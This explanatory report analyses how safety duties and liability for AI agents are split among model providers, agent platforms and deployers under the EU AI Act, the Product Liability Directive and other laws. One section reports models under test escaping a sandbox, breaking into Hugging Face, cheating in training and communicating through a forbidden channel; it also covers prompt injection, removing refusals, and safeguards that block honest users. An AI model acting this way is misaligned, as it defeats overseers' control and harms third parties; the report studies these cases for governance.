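# Dividing Safety Responsibility Between AI Model Providers, Agent Platforms and Deployers

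## Why does a general agent platform's risk depend on its deployer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening web pages, sending messages or running code, and works out the steps itself. A general agent platform is a product that connects a model to tools, memory and permissions so that customers can build or run agents for their own purposes. Much of the danger depends on what those customers later choose to use the agents for, which makes it hard to say which company is responsible for which precautions.

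### Who controls what

The model provider trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on) and supplies it to others. Training largely determines what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including which requests it refuses. The agent platform controls which tools an agent can reach, what information carries over between sessions, and which actions need a person's permission. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to a particular use under its own authority. It picks the purpose, writes the instructions, provides the data and passwords, and decides whether anyone checks the work. The affected person, such as a traveller, a job applicant or the owner of a computer that the agent connects to, usually has no part in any of these decisions.

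One company can hold several of these roles, and the names for them vary. Under the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that uses a system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call that organisation the "user" and reserve "deployer" for intermediary firms that adapt a model for a narrower use.

Knowledge, like control, is unevenly spread. Reed and colleagues, a group at Queen Mary University of London whose work Microsoft funded, point out that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models. The deployer understands its own use best but may not know about faults that others found further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep a risk quiet for commercial reasons, or may never have noticed it. Some risks belong to no single supplier because they arise only when one company's model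 is used with another company's tools.

The deployer's control is also limited. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, from solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. The human user keeps goal autonomy and grants solution autonomy to the agent. The agent can therefore act improperly even when the deployer's instruction is proper.

### Three deployers on one platform

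Suppose three companies use the same agent platform, with the same model and the same tools for browsing, email, code execution and payments. A travel agency uses it to book trips, a retailer uses it to rank job applicants, and a firm that says it tests network security uses it to probe computer systems.

| Tool | Travel agency | Retailer | Security-testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Compares fares | Reads applicants' public profiles | Maps a target's websites and login pages |
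| Email | Sends itineraries | Invites or rejects applicants | Sends staff fake messages to see who clicks |
| Code execution | Sorts timetables | Scores CVs | Runs attacks against the target's software |
| Payments | Buys tickets | Buys job advertisements | Rents servers |

When the travel agency's agent makes a mistake, such as booking a ticket for the wrong date or the same room twice, the usual loss is money. The customer notices quickly and can often get a refund.

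The retailer's agent reads documents and ranks job applicants, and nothing in its logs would look alarming. But an applicant it wrongly ranks at the bottom may miss out on a job and never learn why, and a systematic fault would affect every similar applicant the same way. A platform that rated its customers' risk by how powerful their tools looked would probably rate the retailer among the safest.

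The risk posed by the security firm depends almost entirely on whether the owner of the systems has agreed to the test. Without that consent, the firm is breaking into somebody's computers rather than providing a useful service, even though the commands may be identical. The consent is set out in a contract between the firm and its client, which neither the platform nor the model provider has signed, and it can end overnight when the contract runs out.

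These are context-dependent hazards, meaning dangers whose size depends mainly on who uses an agent, where and for what. The tools still matter, since the security firm could do much less damage without code execution. But no one could tell from a list of tools that the retailer's use deserves more care than the travel agency's, or whether the security firm is honest.

### Misuse, carelessness and defects

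Harm can reach the affected person from three sources, and they call for different precautions.

Some deployers misuse the platform deliberately. A supposed security firm might have no clients and test systems in order to rob them, or a travel agency might be a front whose agent sends fake booking confirmations that ask for card details. These deployers know what is happening and have every reason to hide it, so a duty that relies on their honesty will do little to stop them.

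In careless deployment, nobody intends harm. The travel agency gives its agent a company card with no spending limit. The retailer never compares the agent's rankings with those of an experienced recruiter. An employee of the security firm mistypes a range of network addresses, and the agent attacks a neighbouring business overnight. An attentive deployer could have prevented all three, and the platform could have helped prevent some of them, for instance by setting a low default spending limit that the customer could raise.

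A defect in the model or platform can cause harm even when the deployer is honest and careful. The agent may go beyond its permissions to finish a task. It may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page (an attack called prompt injection). A fault in the platform may let one customer's agent use another customer's passwords.

*We have no Science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, summarises an expert consensus report that classifies risks differently, separating malicious use from malfunctions. Malfunctions range from a product that fails because someone deployed it in the wrong environment to loss of control over autonomous systems. This category is too broad for dividing up duties because it includes both failures caused by a deployer's bad choice and loss of control, which can happen even when the deployer chose well.

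In practice, harm will often have more than one source. If the retailer's agent marks down older applicants, the bias may have come from the model's training, but the retailer also failed to check for it, so the model provider and the retailer may both be at fault.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for assessing risk downstream of the model. They start with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may tell its recipient that a deadline is close and that she must open a link, as many honest emails do. The message is criminal because of the page behind the link, and the person who asks a model to write the email need not show it that page. A model therefore can't be reliably prevented from writing phishing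 emails unless it is prevented from writing emails at all.

Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the output, and a person who means harm decides which of those facts to give the model. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from an honest one, and stricter refusals will block honest users too. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

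They allow exceptions. AI-made child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know who consented. They still thought models should refuse to generate any nudes, because society loses little by it, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. A control inside the model can therefore make sense even when the model cannot tell good uses from bad, as long as the good uses it blocks have little value. Security testing is too valuable to block this way, and honest testers need the same abilities that attackers want.

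According to the paper, upstream companies can also see some of how their models are used. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of past requests from one account, which the paper considers far easier than judging each request as it arrives. The paper also says that developers, who profit from the good uses, morally ought to bear some of the cost of the bad ones.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models (training them to behave as intended) has some uses.

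Agents weaken the 2024 argument in one respect. If an agent writes the email, builds the page behind the link and collects the passwords, its working record contains the whole fraud, and a filter could catch it there. But a careful criminal can split the work between accounts or platforms, and no context inside the system can establish that a client's letter of consent is genuine.

A larger limit is that the essay is mainly about misuse. It describes its argument as applying "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by completing a task in a way its makers did not intend.

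### A hazard with no outside deployer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its own models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The models escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. It said that, for the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and later added that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release. No customer had chosen a purpose for the models or given them instructions. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

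Some of the causes lay in training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to cheat during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. It also found that the training then reinforced this behavior. The agents also rarely gave up. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through a channel they were not supposed to have.

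A well-meaning deployer could end up with an agent that has tendencies like these. If a travel agency asks its agent for a seat on a sold-out flight, the agent can't complete the task honestly, and what it does next depends partly on what its training rewarded. The incident shows that the tendency can form before the agent has any customers, though it doesn't measure how often a commercial product would misbehave in this way.

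In a later test modelled on the incident, OpenAI found that a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory setups. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, it is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety depends on the setting as well as the model.

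But OpenAI chose the tasks, lowered the model's refusals and ran the test without the monitoring that, by its own later estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) therefore objects to describing agents as "going rogue", because the phrase hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI was in effect model provider, platform and deployer at once. The case is therefore strong evidence that a serious hazard can arise entirely upstream of any outside deployer, though only weak evidence that the danger lay in the model alone.

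In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. But they still hold their older view that additional effort should go first to controlling agents from outside, through limits and monitoring, and only then to alignment.

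Hugging Face's experience supports the 2024 argument fairly well. Its staff needed to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and they first tried commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. An honest security-testing firm would have its requests blocked in the same way, and a dishonest firm could also avoid the safeguards by running an open-weight model.

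Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists as unsettled whether the companies that develop AI systems or the consumers who buy them should be accountable. The question probably can't be answered by choosing one or the other, because different parties know and control different things. For example, a security firm and its client are the only ones who know first-hand whether the client agreed to a test, while only the model provider can change what training rewarded. It makes more sense to assign some duties to whoever chooses the purpose and others to whoever supplies the capability, whatever the customer does with it.

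## What duties does the law assign before harm occurs?

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on this subject. It assigns each company duties according to its role in the supply chain, and many of the heaviest duties apply only to particular uses, such as hiring. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some deadlines and spelled out more of suppliers' duties to the companies that build on their products. American states, Singapore and the UK have taken narrower approaches.

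### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act treats models and systems separately. Its term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model." A system is what people use, such as a chat assistant or a recruiting tool. The Act has no category for agent platforms, but a company that combines someone else's model with tools and sells the result will usually be the provider of an AI system. If that system can serve many purposes, the Act calls it a "general-purpose AI system."

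Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has another company develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts private individuals from deployer duties when their use is purely personal, so someone who uses an agent to plan a family holiday has none.

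Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

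| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for regulators; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | All of the above, and also test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattack | 2 August 2025 |
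| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks and data quality; document the system; design it so that people can oversee it; assess it before sale; register it where the Act requires; correct faults | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the provider's instructions; appoint competent people to oversee the system; monitor it and keep its logs; report serious incidents; tell the people affected | The same two dates |

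A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 under the original Act. They were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. Some products may remain exempt for longer, because systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly.

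The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 16*, the provider must also have a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark used on other regulated products. Providers of hiring tools do the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside inspector.

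A deployer's duties are lighter and concern how it runs the system. If the retailer from the earlier example bought a finished recruiting tool, it would have to assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it was using AI in decisions about them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* states that an employer using such a system on its own staff must first inform the workers and their representatives. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. This duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary retailer would be exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until January 2027.

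Of the three deployers in the earlier example, only the retailer uses AI for a purpose on the AI Act's high-risk list. Booking travel isn't on the list, which seems right. Security testing isn't on it either, although a dishonest security firm could do more damage than the other two deployers combined. The list mostly protects people from unfair or unsafe decisions about them. The Act's safeguards against a dishonest security firm come mainly from the model provider's duties under Article 55. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names cyberattacks among the systemic risks that providers must assess.

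The Commission has begun to use its powers over model providers. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check information such as evaluation results and computing use.

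### When is a general-purpose platform high-risk?

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. A platform could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product as a general assistant and never mentioning recruitment.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) covers providers that present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

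A disclaimer doesn't help a provider whose other material contradicts it. Suppose an agent platform's terms of service forbid using it for recruitment, but its website carries a case study about a shop that used it to hire staff. Under paragraph 12, the platform would still be offering a high-risk system. To keep hiring out of the intended purpose, it would have to state the limit clearly and consistently in its contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents.

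This approach has a legal weakness. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably specified nothing about it. Two paragraphs earlier, the draft states that reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition. The two paragraphs are compatible if promising that a product will do almost anything counts as specifying all of its foreseeable uses. That reading is reasonable, but a court could reject it, because the guidelines won't be binding even when final and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

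The May text still appears to be the latest version. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

If paragraph 12 is kept, many platforms will probably exclude all high-risk uses, because they would otherwise have to meet the high-risk requirements for every listed use the product could serve, including exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment. Such exclusions would make companies' marketing more honest. Under Article 25, they would also leave more of the responsibility with a retailer that uses the product for an excluded purpose anyway.

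### When does a deployer become the provider?

Article 25 covers companies that change a product after somebody else has put it on the market. The rules below come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July amendments.

1. **A trigger occurs.** A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, if it substantially modifies one, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.
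2. **The role moves.** The new provider takes on all the Article 16 duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system.
3. **The original provider helps.** It must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing.
4. **Unless it ruled this out.** The original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

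Before the July amendments, the Act required cooperation but gave little detail about what to hand over. The amendments added the specific list in the third step, which should make it harder for suppliers to withhold information about known faults.

But the exemption in the fourth step overlaps with paragraph 12, and together they leave a general agent platform with little duty to help. The table shows who would be the provider if the retailer used a product to rank job applicants. It assumes that the retailer doesn't rebrand or substantially modify the product and that the draft guidelines don't change.

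| How the supplier presents its product | Provider of the high-risk system | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for almost anything, with no consistent limits | The supplier | All the Article 16 duties |
| Terms forbid hiring, but advertising promotes it | The supplier | All the Article 16 duties |
| Every document excludes hiring | The retailer | No help under Article 25(2) |
| Sold only for booking travel, with no mention of hiring | The retailer | Documents, known faults and access for testing |

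A platform that states no limits on use becomes the provider itself, while one that consistently excludes high-risk uses has no duty to help a customer who changes the product's purpose. That duty therefore falls mainly on makers of narrow products, such as travel-booking tools, who never thought to forbid their use in recruitment. This seems odd, since a travel-booking company is not the supplier whose knowledge a recruiter most needs.

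The exemption has a fair justification. A retailer that ignores a clear prohibition has chosen to take the risk, and it could have bought a tool from a vendor that accepts hiring as a purpose. But applicants bear the consequences too. The retailer would have to document and test a system whose inner workings it can't see, and the company best placed to explain them could decline to do so.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies several unsettled points about the exemption. The Act doesn't specify where the prohibition has to appear, or whether the provider must back it up with technical measures such as blocking recruitment requests. It also doesn't require a company that changes a system to tell the original provider, so the provider might never find out.

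Paragraph 4 of Article 25 may partly close the gap. It requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no exemption for suppliers who forbade high-risk use. A platform could therefore have no duty to help under paragraph 2 but still have one under paragraph 4. The July amendments kept both paragraphs, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that might clarify which prevails.

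### The retailer's recruitment tool

Schnurr describes two ways a company might come to use AI for hiring. In one, a retailer buys a purpose-built tool from a vendor that has assessed it for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. At first the vendor is the provider and the retailer is only a deployer. Then the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor never tested the tool on, and adds a feature that scores videos of candidates.

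The retailer's change is probably a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. The retailer would then become the provider and need a new conformity assessment. Under EU guidance on product rules, it could reuse tests of the parts it hadn't changed. Some versions of the video feature would be illegal no matter who was responsible, because the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces.

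Schnurr then varies the case by changing one thing at a time, and leaves the answers open:

- **The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.** No code changes and the use is still recruitment, but the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level roles. A tool that ranks shop assistants well may rank accountants badly, so there is a good argument that this goes beyond the assessed purpose.
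- **The retailer retrains the tool each year on recent applications.** If the vendor planned for this in its assessment and the results stay within the limits it set, the retailer has not substantially modified the tool. If retraining shifts the scores of, say, older applicants beyond those limits, it may have.
- **The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.** It does this through settings that the vendor supplied, which suggests that the vendor foresaw such changes. Extreme settings could still produce a tool that nobody has tested.
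- **The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.** Here the vendor made the change and remains the provider. The retailer could find that its tool ranks people differently even though it did nothing.

Whether a customer that adapts the tool takes over as provider usually depends on what the vendor's original assessment covered, and the vendor chooses that scope. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start but lets customers adapt the tool without becoming its provider, while a narrow one leaves them to do the reassessments. The division of duties is therefore partly a commercial choice, and the retailer could make a broad assessment a condition of the purchase if it knew to ask for one.

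In the other case there is no assessment to refer to. A company licenses a general-purpose system that is not high-risk and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and CVs, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't modified the underlying technology. The retailer in the earlier example, which set up a general agent to rank applicants, would be in the same position if its platform had excluded hiring from the intended purpose.

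The Act is harder to apply when a company buys a general assistant for all its employees, including personnel staff. They rank applicants by hand but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. The Act lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Summarising CVs might qualify, although a bad summary can ruin an applicant's chances just as a low score can. Comparing candidates looks much more like ranking them, and the exception is not available for systems that profile people.

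Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a higher threshold, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The concern is still reasonable, because a small firm whose personnel officer pastes three CVs into a chat window can't realistically prepare the technical file for a high-risk product. But a high threshold would let companies start automating hiring through the habits of individual staff, without anyone deciding to do it.

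### When an agent takes on hiring by itself

Agents can also trigger the rules without any person choosing the high-risk use. Schnurr imagines a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and the use of outside tools. Once a company connects it to internal software, the system might carry out high-risk tasks as steps towards a broader goal, even though nobody deployed it for those tasks.

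Suppose the retailer tells its agent to get a new shop ready to open by March. The agent orders shelving, books an electrician and finds that the shop has no staff. It advertises the jobs, reads 300 applications, rejects 270 and schedules interviews for the manager with the other 30 applicants. The manager sees the interviews but never learns how the agent chose the candidates.

An automated system has now screened job applicants, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. Article 25 makes a company the provider if it changes the system's purpose, but it isn't clear that the retailer did so by asking for a shop to be opened. If the platform's documents all exclude recruitment, the platform did not intend this use either. There may then be no provider of a high-risk system, and because the deployer's duties under Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems, the retailer might not have had to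 oversee the screening or tell the applicants about it.

Schnurr says that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance. One way to fill the gap would be for regulators to say that a company which gives an agent a broad goal accepts every task that reaching the goal foreseeably involves. Opening a shop obviously involves hiring people, so the retailer would be responsible here. That rule would be harsher on a company whose agent did something unexpected.

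They could instead hold the platform responsible, since it decided how freely the agent could choose its own tasks. Paragraph 12 already partly supports this, because its test is which uses are foreseeable given what a system can do. For its exclusion of hiring to count, a platform might have to make the agent stop and ask before rejecting an applicant. This approach seems more promising for preventing harm, because the platform can build that check once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to predict everything its agent might try. The Act's current text doesn't clearly require it.

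### When does changing the model make a company its provider?

A separate test applies to changes to the model itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies one may become the provider of the modified version. According to Schnurr's summary, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' working measure is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

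A company often won't know how much computation was used to train the original model. It can then use a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations, a third of the 10²³ at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of 10²⁵.

Few deployers would come near either threshold. A common estimate for training is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If the retailer trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of old applications, it would use about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸, or 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than 1/500 of the lower threshold. Because it chose the purpose, the retailer could easily be the provider of a high-risk system while another company remained the provider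 of the model.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though a convenient one because companies can count it. A small amount of extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Someone who did that to an open-weight model and offered it on an agent platform would make the model much less safe while using far less than the threshold of a third of the original computing power. A company that does cross the threshold takes on the model provider's duties only for what it changed, and the original provider keeps its duties for the rest.

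### Laws and guidance outside the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its main duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Deployers and agent platforms that run on another company's model have no duties of this kind.

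New York's RAISE Act, as amended to follow California's approach, also places duties on large model developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law would help the retailer's applicants, because an unfair ranking is far from catastrophic and the model developer may not know that it happened.

Colorado's AI law does cover the applicants. The state passed it in 2024 and has since revised it, but every version has divided duties between the developers and deployers of systems that influence important decisions about people, including hiring. Developers must give deployers documentation about the system. Deployers must tell people that the system is being used, explain decisions that go against them, and give them a chance to correct wrong information and get a human review. Most of these duties would fall on the retailer, which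 deals with the applicants and knows why it is hiring.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to decide in advance which tools and data an agent may reach, to have people approve significant actions, to test and monitor the agent, and to tell users what it can do. Under the framework, an organisation remains accountable for its agents even when it bought them from someone else. Requiring approval before any rejection would have stopped the retailer's agent that hired staff unasked, but a careless retailer is the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

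The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom work together on digital matters as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. According to its web page, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these products. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

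The supplier of a personal agent has much of the responsibility under this approach because it deals directly with the consumer. When Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law covered the agent like any other product. Meta must give its customers clear and complete information and fair terms.

According to the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business that uses agents to serve its own customers is responsible for what they do in the same way as for what its employees do, even if another company designed or supplied the agents. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The travel agency would therefore be responsible if its agent misled customers about refunds, and could not pass the blame to the platform. Job applicants are not the retailer's customers, so they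 would have to rely on data protection and equality law instead.

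## Who is liable after harm occurs?

A safety duty requires a company to take certain precautions, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is harmed. Liability is an obligation to pay for a loss that has already happened, and the injured person usually has to sue to establish it. A retailer that never assigns anyone to oversee its recruitment tool has breached a safety duty under the AI Act, but it may owe nobody compensation if the tool ranks every applicant fairly. A company can also follow every regulation and still have to pay damages. The two are connected because a court may treat a broken safety rule as evidence of carelessness, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take precautions that regulators haven't thought of.

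An injured person might show that a company broke a contract, acted carelessly, supplied a defective product or helped somebody else do wrong. Each claim needs different evidence and works better against some companies in the supply chain than others.

### Claims against the deployer

The deployer is usually the easiest party to sue, because the injured person doesn't have to explain why the AI made its mistake. After the chatbot on its website promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal sided with the passenger. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing their employees with software. He also describes a German ruling from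 June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google built both the model and the product, so that ruling doesn't settle how to divide liability between separate companies.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view in September 2026, saying that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). He has been more cautious about penalising makers of general tools. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* notes that he dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought that punishing a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool stretched the agency's powers. An agent platform could make the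 same argument about a dishonest customer. The FTC is still examining developers, however. In October, Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the agency planned to seek testimony from executives at leading AI companies.

A deployer that has paid compensation may try to recover the money from its platform. Their contract mostly determines whether it can. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how contracts can settle risks in advance. For example, a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. The paper also warns that stronger companies can disclaim responsibility at every level until the end user carries most of the risk.

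Contracts usually bind only the parties who made them. The travel agency's customer has a contract with the agency, but the retailer's rejected applicants have no contract and must rely on other law, such as discrimination law, which may extend to suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that an applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a company that sold screening software, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. That theory would be harder to use against a general agent platform, which is further from the hiring decision than a company that sells a screening product.

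### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving carelessness. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

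The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. An agent platform that sells an AI system would therefore count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, its ability to keep learning, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity. Under this test, a platform whose agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page could well be defective, because such prompt injection is a known attack. A general warning that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly wouldn't be enough, since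 under the directive's preamble a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If a model's defect makes an agent dangerous, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the model provider or the platform, and the two companies can then dispute their shares. The model provider has a defence if the fault lay in the platform's design, such as a decision to let agents make payments of any size without approval. A deployer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes an injured stranger.

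Claimants rarely have the logs or test results they need to prove a defect. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

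A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or supplies it to others. Merely using a product badly isn't enough. The test resembles the one for changing roles under the AI Act, and depends on whether the change created or increased a risk that the original manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment. The deployer isn't liable for defects in parts that its modification didn't affect.

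The directive's largest limitation for agents is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or loss of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't qualify.

| Harm | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it |
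| An agent books a traveller on the wrong flight | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent unfairly rejects a job applicant | No, because discrimination alone isn't covered |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |

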